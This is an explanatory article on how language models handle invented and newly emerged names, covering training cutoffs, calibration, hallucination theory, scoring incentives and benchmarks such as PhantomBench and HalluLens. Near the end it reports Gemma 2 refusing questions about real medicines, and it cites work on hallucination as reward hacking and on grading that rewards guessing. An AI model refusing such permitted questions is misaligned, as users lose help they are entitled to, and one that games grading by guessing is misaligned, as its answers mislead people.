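# How confident language models are about entities absent from their training data: invented names and newly emerged ones

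## What it means for a name to be absent from the training data

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its developers train it on a very large collection of text, and whatever it can generate about people, places and works without looking anything up comes from that collection. Some of the names users ask about never occurred in it. A name can be absent because it doesn't refer to anything, or because what it refers to became known only after the developers stopped collecting text.

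Suppose one user asks a model about a chemist named Veldrakis, whom a researcher invented last week to test it, and another asks about a minister named Veldrakis, who took office last month. Neither person appears in the model's training data. Researchers want to know whether this absence affects the model's confidence and its readiness to reply "I don't know", and whether the model can tell the invented chemist from the real minister.

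A model stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, not in a file of entries it can consult. Training adjusts the weights so that the text in the collection becomes more probable. If thousands of documents give Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace, "Warsaw" becomes a very likely continuation of "Marie Curie was born in". A fact from a single document usually has a much weaker effect. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, discuss a model's knowledge boundary and stress that recall depends on how well the training text covers an entity.

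A language model computes a probability for every possible next token even when a name is absent from its training data. If the name belongs to a minister called Veldrakis and the prompt is "Veldrakis was born in", "Athens" may well get the highest probability because the surname looks Greek. Nothing in this step corresponds to a failed lookup. Many chat products now run a web search before answering, which can find the minister but doesn't change the model's weights.

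### Where the training data stop

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Developers usually publish this date. The data thin out in the period before it, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. A minister who served in 2015 has by now appeared in news reports, encyclopedia edits and memoirs, while the data include only a few weeks of news about one who took office the month before the cutoff.

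*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) found a slope of this kind in models' knowledge of software. It tested models on functions from 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Scores stayed nearly flat for functions that were the same in every version, but fell toward the newest releases for functions that had changed. Closeness to the cutoff did not explain the fall. A more likely explanation is that programmers had written less about the newer versions by training time.

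Some documentation gives two dates for one model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, which lists June 2026 for both, defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* gives February 2025 as the end date for public web text, so the training data from the next five months is presumably other kinds of material.

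Outside measurements also show that a model's knowledge can end abruptly or decline in stages. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a large set of models 1,713 questions about news events since 2021, graded each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and looked for dates at which the average dropped. Grok-4, from xAI, averaged about 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell steeply. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's declared cutoff was January 2025, so the model's answers were already less accurate for events in the nearly two years before that date. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a first round of training ended in early 2023 and a lighter one followed, but this is a guess, since outsiders cannot see the training process.

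The version of a source that a model fits best can be years older than the cutoff its developer reports. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) calls the date of that version the effective cutoff. The researchers ran monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles through open models to find which month's text each model predicted best. The RedPajama models did best on text from 2019, although their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. New web crawls contain a lot of old text, and deduplication filters miss near-copies, so old versions can outnumber the new one.

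### Four cases and their errors

An absent entity is a person, place, work, organisation or concept whose name does not occur in a model's training data. The chemist is an invented entity, absent because he does not exist. The minister is a new entity, a real person whose name first appeared after the training data was collected.

Obscure real entities and famous fictional ones can both confuse a test of how models handle absent names. An obscure entity existed before the training cutoff, but its name occurs rarely or never in the data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a "New Tail" of facts from after the cutoff from a "Forgotten Past" with little digital presence, which most affects regions that digitised their records late or unevenly. Famous fictional characters such as Sherlock Holmes do not exist, but much has been written about them. *Epistemic Familiarity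 is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives statements about famous fictional entities and statements about synthetic ones the same label, since neither kind is true or false of the real world. The two kinds differ in whether the names plausibly appeared in a model's training data.

The right reply also depends on whether the question is an existence question, which asks whether the named thing exists, or a presupposing question, such as "When was X founded?", which assumes it does.

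| Case | Example | Right reply to an existence question | Right reply to a presupposing question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | Veldrakis, a chemist from a researcher's test | The model knows of no such chemist. A flat "no" would be true, but only by luck. | The model does not recognise the name and cannot describe his work. |
| New entity | Veldrakis, a minister since last month | The model knows of no such minister, but the appointment may be more recent than its data. A flat "no" is false. | The model has no information about her and suggests a current source. |
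| Obscure entity | Veldrakis, a surveyor in an 1870s provincial archive | A tentative "yes" if the data hold a trace of him, otherwise "I don't know". | Whatever the trace supports, with the doubt made plain, or "I don't know". |
| Well-known fiction | Sherlock Holmes | He is not a real person; Arthur Conan Doyle created him. | An answer from the stories, with a note that they are stories. |

With the chemist, the error is false acceptance, which means treating an invented entity as real and describing it. With the minister, a model can make two opposite errors. It may accept that she exists but invent her party, birthplace and career, or it may tell the user that no such minister exists, which is a false denial.

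Suppose a test contains 100 invented names and 100 names of real entities too new to be in the training data. A model that denies the existence of anything it does not recognise would be wrong about all 100 new entities, but would get a perfect score if tested only on the invented names. A model that accepts every name would be right that the 100 new entities exist, but would make up details for all 200 names.

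A model avoids all of these errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer, admitting that it does not know, or reporting that it cannot find the entity. A grader who puts "I know of no minister Veldrakis" and "There is no minister Veldrakis" in the same category would miss that the first is an abstention and the second is a false denial.

### Measuring confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, but its answer is itself generated text and may not match anything else in the model's behaviour.

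Researchers who can see the probabilities behind the output can take confidence from the answer token instead. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, have a model choose between "1" for true and "2" for false, and compute

confidence in "true" = p(1) / (p(1) + p(2)).

If confidence is calculated as p(1) / (p(1) + p(2)), it is 0.9 when p(1) is 0.54 and p(2) is 0.06. It is also 0.9 when they are 0.09 and 0.01, although nine tenths of the probability is then on other replies, possibly including "I don't know". For absent names, the probability this formula leaves out may be the informative part.

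When researchers can see only a model's text output, they can estimate its confidence by asking the same question ten times and counting how many answers agree. Seven answers of "Athens" would give a score of 0.7. This works better for some questions than for others. If a chemist is absent from the training data, the model's guesses at his year of birth will probably vary, but it may call him Greek nine times out of ten because his surname looks Greek. That agreement reflects the spelling of his name, not knowledge about him.

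Many tests only count abstentions, which do not strictly measure confidence. Confidence is a matter of degree, and a model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold that training and instructions can change. Two models may both assign a probability of 0.3 to their best guess at a minister's political party, yet one may answer while the other declines.

Pęzik and colleagues told every model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" when it didn't know. On events after the last drop in accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% of the questions, Grok-4 77% and Claude Sonnet 4 95%. These rates don't show whether GPT-OSS-120B was more confident in its wrong answers or just more willing to guess. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 29% of the questions from the years it knew best. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a developer may train a model to decline questions about events after a stated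 cutoff date, even if its training data run later.

It helps to report abstentions alongside right and wrong answers. Anthropic (2026) describes on its Transparency Hub a test in which models answer factual questions without web access, and each response is counted as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Claude Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones. If both models faced the same questions, Sonnet 5.5 must have declined less often.

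A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true. If a model is 90% confident in each of 20 claims and 12 are true, its accuracy is 60% and it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two classes. It is the chance that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose a model rates the chance that a name is real, and gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three real names and 0.6 and 0.2 to two invented ones. The real name scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a real and an invented name (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

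A model can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving all five scores leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but lowers the average score from 0.58 to 0.29, while the true share of real names is 0.6. If a test instead mixes 50 invented chemists with 50 new ministers, and the model gives every name a 50% chance of being real, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, because it can't tell the two groups apart. The calibration is perfect only because half the names are real. On a test with 90 chemists and 10 ministers, the same 50% would be far too high. So a calibration figure for absent names means little unless it is reported with the proportions of invented and real names in the test.

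### Establishing absence

All of this assumes that the name is absent from the training data, which is hard to show. The best evidence comes from models with public training text. Srinivas and colleagues searched The Pile, the open collection used to train the Pythia models, for samples of 500 real and 500 synthetic names for each type of fact in their dataset. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median synthetic name between 0 and 2 times. Some of the "unseen" names were therefore in the data, presumably because real people or firms have them. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) kept only made-up names with no match in Dolma, an open collection that ends in 2023, but most of the models they tested were trained on other text.

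A search of this kind matches strings of letters rather than entities, so it can miss someone whose foreign name is in the data under another transliteration. A new minister has usually had an earlier career. If she spent ten years as a mayor, her name may be in the data and only the appointment missing. A newly founded organisation or a newly coined title is a cleaner test.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models. Anthropic, for example, describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "a proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets and other sources, such as text from other models. Researchers therefore check names against databases and the web instead. The synthetic city names that Dies and colleagues use had passed a check against GeoNames, a geographic database, and then targeted web searches, but Dies and colleagues still write that they cannot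 guarantee that every name is absent from the training data. They prefer synthetic names to obscure real ones because nobody can establish whether the obscure ones occur there. Web searches are also limited because they cover the web as it is today, not as it was when a developer copied it. Once researchers publish a list of invented names on the web, later models can learn from it.

For new entities, researchers rely on dates. If the minister took office after the cutoff, her appointment should not be in the data, but that inference depends on the cutoff being accurate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's actual knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date. Newer facts can come from user preference data that developers gather later, or from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The release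 date is a safer boundary. Pęzik and colleagues point out that it is a hard limit for a model with downloadable weights, but they consider it less reliable for models that outsiders can reach only through a vendor's interface.

Questioning a model also cannot establish that a name was absent from its training data, because a model can give an outdated or empty answer even when the name was there. *ViAdminShift* (2026) examines Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the country's administrative map. Most of the models that had learned of the reform still answered plain questions from the old map, but gave the new map when the question named the reform.

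## What can be inferred from not recognising a name

Imagine a reasoner that remembers everything in the training data and makes no mistakes with probabilities. It meets the name Veldrakis and does not recognise it. Let U stand for that event. Bayes' rule gives the odds that Veldrakis is invented rather than new:

P(invented | U) / P(new | U) = [P(U | invented) / P(U | new)] × [P(invented) / P(new)]

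The bar means "given", so P(U | new) is the chance that the reasoner fails to recognise a name if it belongs to a new entity. P(invented) / P(new) is the prior odds, or how often users ask about invented entities compared with new ones. Failing to recognise the name should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, P(U | invented) / P(U | new).

That factor is close to 1. The reasoner will fail to recognise almost every invented name, except a few that happen to belong to real people, like some of the synthetic names that Srinivas and colleagues found in The Pile. It will also fail to recognise almost every new entity, except a few that were in the news before the cutoff. If the rates were, say, 97% and 95%, the ratio would be 1.02, and prior odds of 3 to 1 would become 3.06 to 1. Failing to recognise the name is therefore almost no evidence about whether Veldrakis is the chemist or the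 minister.

Not recognising a name is strong evidence that it was not famous before the cutoff. If the reasoner fails to recognise only one in 1,000 names that were famous then, U multiplies the odds of "invented" against "famous" by 970. A flat denial is therefore sometimes safe. A war between France and Spain in 1911 would appear in thousands of documents, and the date rules out the possibility that it is too recent to be in the data. A denial is not safe for a minister said to have taken office last month, because she would be missing from the data even if she exists.

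Each further clue in the question multiplies the odds again. Suppose users mention an event from this week in one of every five questions about new entities, but in one of every 50 about invented ones (these rates are made up too). Such a mention cuts the odds of invention by a factor of ten, from 3 to 1 to 0.3 to 1. The form of a name can be just as informative. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a prompt about "The 15 Elves of San Salami", which few readers would take for recent news. Careful test designers remove this clue by making invented names look like real ones.

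The only remaining guide to whether an unrecognised name is invented is the prior probability, which depends on who is asking. Nearly every unrecognised name on a benchmark of made-up names is invented, while nearly all of those in a newsroom are new or obscure. A citation checker that treats every unmatched reference as fabricated will flag genuine papers from recent months.

### How the odds change after the cutoff

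The prior also changes with time, because new entities keep appearing after the training data end. In a made-up example, one month after the cutoff, users ask each day about 100 names that the reasoner does not recognise, of which 30 are invented, 60 obscure and 10 new. Seventeen months later, they still ask about 30 invented and 60 obscure names a day, but now also about 110 new ones. New names have then risen from 10% to 55% of the unrecognised names, while invented names have fallen from 30% to 15% and obscure ones from 60% to 30%.

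| Of 100 unrecognised names | One month after the cutoff | Eighteen months after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 30 | 15 |
| Obscure | 60 | 30 |
| New | 10 | 55 |
| Probability of invention | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Odds of invented to new | 3 to 1 | 3 to 11 |

The probability that a name is invented halves, although nothing about the names, the users' pranks or the reasoner's memory has changed. "There is no such person" would be false for 70 of the 100 names one month after the cutoff and for 85 at eighteen months. To adjust for this, the reasoner needs to know both its training cutoff and today's date. Without the date, it has no reason to use the second column instead of the first.

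### Questions about attributes

The two cases also differ if the user asks where Veldrakis was born, because the minister has a birthplace and the invented person does not. Suppose that 80% of real people with surnames like the minister's were born in Greece. A reasoner that answers "Greece" with 80% confidence for every new real person with such a surname will be right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated despite knowing nothing about them beyond their surnames. A surname is less informative about a birthday, but a confidence of 1/365 in any given date is also calibrated.

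The invented chemist has no birthplace, so any confidence above zero in an answer is too high. The reply "Greece, 80%" is therefore overconfident by 80 percentage points on a test of invented entities, although the same reply is perfectly calibrated on a test of new ones.

A reasoner that can't tell whether the person is real should estimate the chance that "Greece" is correct as P(real | U) × 0.8, where "real" covers both obscure and new entities. Using the table's numbers and assuming that obscure people follow the same pattern, this is 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 at one month and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 at eighteen months. Alternatively, it can say, "If this is a real person, the surname suggests Greece." It can then keep its 80% confidence for real people without claiming anything about invented ones.

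### How much is missing from a sample

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed. Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models generate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the explanation to a wider class of errors. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

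Take a collection with a million mentions of people, of which 200,000 are of someone who occurs only once. How likely is it that the next mention from the same source is of someone who isn't in the collection? Remove one mention at a time and check whether that person still occurs in the rest. In 200,000 cases out of a million the answer is no, so about one mention in five is of someone whom the other mentions do not cover. The Good–Turing estimate uses exactly this fraction:

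missing mass ≈ (number of items that occur exactly once) / (sample size)

The missing mass is the total probability of everything the sample left out. Alan Turing had the idea of estimating it from the sample, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to a bound in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the estimate's error is at most 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) with probability at least 1 − γ, where N is the sample size. For a million mentions and γ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.006, so the missing mass in the example is within 0.6 percentage points of 20% with probability at least 99%.

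This estimate gives only a total, so it doesn't show whether Veldrakis is one of the people the collection missed. It also assumes that the next mention comes from the same source as the others, but the source changes after the cutoff. Counting the names that appear once in data ending in June therefore gives no estimate of how many people will become known in July.

Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to "factoids", their term for arbitrary pieces of information such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the world is static, that the training data contain only true factoids, and that false factoids vastly outnumber true ones. They also assume that, given the training data, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true, which is similar to assuming a likelihood ratio of 1.

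They call a model calibrated if the factoids it generates with a given probability occur in natural text with that same probability on average. Their simplest result is that, with probability at least 99% over training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and falsehoods are plentiful. If 20% of the facts occur once, about a fifth of natural text consists of facts that the training data missed, so a calibrated model must spend about a fifth of its output on unseen factoids. It has no way to pick out the true ones, and nearly all of that fifth will be false.

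Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from hallucinating. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data, such as any birthplace for Veldrakis. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions on sparse and equally likely facts, a model with a positive innovation rate hallucinates with high probability whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone will not prevent this.

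### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues reach a more general bound by comparing two tasks. One is generating text. The other, which they call Is-It-Valid, is sorting valid statements from errors. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the training distribution p, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are picked uniformly from the set E of plausible errors. Any language model can do this sorting: label a statement x valid if the model's probability for it, p̂(x), is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of statements that this rule gets wrong, and err the probability that the model generates an error. Then

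err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and T is the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. The term δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)| is the absolute difference between the total probability of T under the model and under the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. An error that the rule labels valid comes up in the sorting task with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often. The other kind of mistake is a valid statement below the threshold. If such statements make up a share b of the training distribution, they add b/2 to err_iiv. The total probability the model assigns to statements below the threshold is within δ of b. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each has a probability of at most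 1/|E|, and the rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small, because if scaling all the probabilities in T up or down would improve the predictions, training tends to rescale them. Kalai and colleagues prove the same bound for models that respond to prompts, with |V|/|E| replaced by the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays this ratio is 2/364, since the right date and "I don't know" are both valid. With made-up values of 0.10 for err_iiv and 0.02 for δ, the model errs at least 17% of the time.

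For arbitrary facts, they recover a version of the earlier result that allows for prompts and abstentions. Let sr be the number of prompts that occur exactly once with an answer, divided by the number N of training examples. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. With sr = 0.20, a billion examples and 364 wrong dates for each birthday, the bound is about 0.19 − δ. It is also nearly tight, because Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to sr.

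The bound fits birthdays better than publications. Kalai and Vempala expected few references to appear only once in training data, because authors and indexes list each paper many times. They made an exception for papers too recent for anyone to have listed. Yet models have invented many references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would. If so, a real model will also fail to recognise some names it saw in training, and "obscure" names will make up a larger share of its unrecognised names than of the ideal reasoner's.

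### When answering pays

After pretraining, developers put a model through post-training, which turns it into an assistant and could teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more often, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

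The proof assumes that every question has a correct answer other than an abstention. A question about an invented chemist's birthplace has one only if the grader accepts "there is no such chemist". Suppose a test accepts that answer and mixes names in the proportions of the one-month column. Guessing "Greece" then earns 0.56 points on average, denying that Veldrakis exists earns 0.30, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the question asks for a birthday, a guess earns only 0.70/365, or about 0.002, so denial is the best reply. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore reward false denials as well as fabrications. At eighteen months, denial would still score higher than guessing a birthday, by 0.15 to 0.002, though it would be false for 85 names out of 100.

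A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that answers with a probability c of being right can expect

c − L(1 − c)

points. This is above zero exactly when c > L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. Then L = t/(1 − t), so a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.) Giving a fraction t of a point for abstaining and nothing for errors creates the same incentive.

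The table applies this rule to the made-up numbers for an unrecognised Veldrakis.

| Reply | Chance of being right at one month | Chance of being right at eighteen months | Better than abstaining at a penalty of 1? | Better than abstaining at a penalty of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Veldrakis exists" | 0.70 | 0.85 | Yes | Only at eighteen months |
| "Veldrakis does not exist" | 0.30 | 0.15 | No | No |
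| "Born in Greece" | 0.56 | 0.68 | Yes | No |
| "Born on 3 May" | 0.002 | 0.002 | No | No |

The right policy therefore depends on the name, the date and the stakes. Using a single penalty for all errors is also a simplification, since a false denial may do more or less harm than a wrong birthplace. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from errors varies with context, and propose stating the scoring rule in each test question.

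They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. As a simple remedy for hallucination, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the remedy lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without it, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. But SimpleQA asks about real things, and the remedy is weaker for names absent from the training data, because a model's two guesses often agree when both are based on the surname.

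### How far the theorems reach

Strictly, these theorems do not apply to entities wholly outside the training distribution. The bound with prompts weights each question by its probability in that distribution, so a question about a minister who took office after the cutoff has almost no weight. Kalai and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prompt distribution "unrealistic" and expect even more errors where it fails, but they don't prove this. The preprint deals with unfamiliar prompts in one informal paragraph. Kalai and Vempala set fabricated prompts aside as a separate cause of hallucination, remarking that a model is unlikely to break off and admit ignorance if its training data contain no such retractions.

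Part of the reasoning does apply to new entities. The supplement's proof relies on the fact that the trained model cannot depend on the answers to questions it never saw, so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. The minister's birthday fits this description well. If nothing in the question hints at the answer and k answers are equally likely, any guess is right with probability 1/k. The theorems do not determine how often a model will guess rather than abstain on such questions.

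Invented entities fit Kalai and colleagues' analysis of arbitrary facts less well. In it, each question has a correct answer and a rate at which the training text supplies that answer instead of "I don't know". The closest match to an invented chemist is a question with a rate of zero, to which a calibrated model would always reply "I don't know". But the model they construct to show that the bound is tight already has the right rate for each question, whereas a reasoner who doesn't recognise a name doesn't know that rate.

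The definition of truth causes a further problem. Das and Srivastava explain that a fact in Kalai and Vempala's framework is any statement that the source of the training data could produce. If that source is fixed at the cutoff, the framework would count both a correct guess about the new minister and a made-up detail about the chemist as hallucinations.

None of these results sets a minimum error rate for chat products either. The bounds are informative only when δ is small, and post-training can make it large. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-answer database would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to every question it didn't contain. It would correctly give that reply about both the chemist and the minister.

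### Objections and replies

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that better incentives cannot solve the problem. In their view, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, has to continue the text, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not the model's knowledge, so it makes up plausible content where data are sparse. They report that an external checker, which compares claims with a structured database and makes the model abstain when a claim fails the check, prevented all false answers in their experiments.

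OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the preprint, answers the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable by arguing that models can abstain when uncertain. This seems right, since "I don't know" is also a continuation, and Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves allow that a model can learn it as a pattern. In Pęzik and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 had no external checker and still declined nearly all questions about the latest events. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case if the task is to tell the chemist from the minister, which requires outside information. But that limit comes from the data and would hold for any reasoner with the same data, whatever its architecture. A checker whose database is older than the minister's appointment would have the same limit.

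A different argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from the theory of computation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. Under that definition, answering "I don't know" to a question that has an answer also counts as a failure. A model could therefore fail without ever stating a falsehood, so the proof has little bearing on whether a model should abstain when asked about Veldrakis.

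Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to a model's inability to retrieve a fact and to training that rewards it for answering anyway, but their analysis does not separate these causes empirically. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs. A test that paired new entities with invented ones would have the same structure.

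## Tests with invented people, places, works and terms

Researchers usually test how a model handles absent names by inventing some. Invented names are easy to generate by the thousand, and the answers are easy to grade because any description of the named thing counts as false acceptance. But these tests cannot detect false denials, so they don't show how the same models would treat a real but new name, such as that of a recently appointed minister.

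### How researchers make the names

The largest of these tests is PhantomBench. Jung and Gonen started from 17 collections of real terms, such as "nuclear chemistry", and names of real entities, such as festivals, conferences, elections and books. To invent a term, a program cuts real words at common prefixes and suffixes and joins the front of one to the back of another, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with other real or blended words, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To invent an entity, it combines a phrase that recurs within a category with a rarer phrase from the same category. For example, "Methods in" occurs in many conference titles, and adding "Intelligent Human" gives the imaginary conference "Methods in Intelligent Human".

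Jung and Gonen then searched for every candidate in Dolma, which holds more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and books. They tried four capitalization patterns for each name and discarded any name that appeared. That left 62,411 names: 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. They excluded people for privacy reasons.

Dolma ends in 2023, so this filter would label a real concept coined in 2024 as nonexistent. A newer model would lose a point for describing the concept correctly, and a model that denied the concept existed would gain one. The risk is tiny for a word like "entermolecule" but larger for events, because the recipe replaces the years in their names with random digits. A name based on an annual championship could get the year 2025 and match a tournament that really took place.

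Some of the terms also have a sensible reading, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never met the phrase could work out what it would mean. Jung and Gonen count any information about a nonexistent concept as a hallucination, which is fair for an invented festival but seems harsh when the meaning can be inferred from the words. They also had two people rate a sample of the names. The raters found no clear difference between invented terms and rare real ones, but they gave invented entities only 2.64 out of 5 for specificity, against 3.62 for rare real entities. A model could take a vague name, such as "Methods in Intelligent Human", as a clue that the entity is invented.

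In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) set two tasks with invented names. For the first, MixedEntities, they swapped words between the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make names like "Penapis lusitanica". They made 2,000 names for each of the four groups and checked them against the databases that had supplied the words. The database used for the biological names has about 145,000 records, but biologists have described well over a million species, so a few of the invented names may belong to real species missing from the database.

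For the second task, GeneratedEntities, Bang and colleagues had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Models often recognise that names they made up are not real. To avoid favouring any one model, three models took turns, with two proposing names and the third combining them. A web search then removed names already in use.

A language model tends to invent probable names, which are sometimes already in its training data. For *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025), GPT-5.1 wrote fictional experts and concepts, and the researchers checked them by hand and on Google Scholar. One expert is "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology". Eleanor Vance is also the heroine of Shirley Jackson's novel *The Haunting of Hill House*, so the name is certainly in models' training data, even if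 the professor is not. Dies and colleagues reduce this problem by building names letter by letter, according to how often letters follow one another in real names.

### How often models accept them

In PhantomBench, models reply in their own words and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each reply is an abstention. The score is the share of replies that are not abstentions. Abstentions include admissions of ignorance, requests for context, corrections of the question, answers to a different question, and flat denials such as "no such festival exists". Jung and Gonen compared the judge with four human annotators on 120 replies and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The test does not measure how confident a model was.

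Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about all 62,411 names. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate of false acceptance, at 7.3%, followed by Qwen 2.5 7B at 9.1%. Averaging the published results the same way gives about 10% for Qwen 3 8B and 17% for Gemma 2 9B. Mistral 7B reached 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%. No model can have learned anything about a festival that doesn't exist, so this tenfold range must come mostly from differences in how the models respond when they have no information. A newer model doesn't necessarily do better, since Gemma 3 succeeded Gemma 2 but had a much higher rate.

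Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3. All of them accepted recombined names more often than names invented by models, with average rates of 58% and 24%. For GPT-4o, the rates were 66% and 19%. One possible reason is that a Latin name contains more information a model can use. "Lusitanica" means "from Portugal", and nearly every well-formed species name in a model's training data belonged to a real species. The two tasks still ranked the models in a similar order. The rank correlation was 0.59, which means that in 62 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the same model did better on both tasks.

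The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, decided whether each reply showed belief that the thing existed, and it agreed with human graders 95% of the time. Its yes-or-no verdicts don't record how much a reply claimed or why a model refused. Asked about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", a Claude model described it as a flowering plant native to Mexico and added that this was all it could confidently provide. That reply counts as false acceptance, the same as a long made-up description would. Gemma 2 refused to discuss the invented medicines, but it also refuses to discuss real ones, so its good score on medicines reflects a safety habit rather than recognition that the names were unfamiliar.

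### Questions that take existence for granted

Most models did worse on questions that presupposed the thing existed than on questions that asked whether it did. Across the six models that answered all of PhantomBench, false acceptance averaged 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about what it meant or referred to. It averaged about 22% for questions about dates and 29% for questions about places.

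Jung and Gonen gave more models a subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The table has some of the results for entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 15.2% | 66.8% | 48.5% | 64.0% |
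| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.3% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is the most striking case. It accepted fewer than one in 20 invented entities as real when asked whether they existed, but four out of five when asked where they were. A model can evidently answer an existence question correctly and still not use that answer when a user asks for something else. Testing GPT-OSS-20B only with existence questions would make it appear to handle invented names very well.

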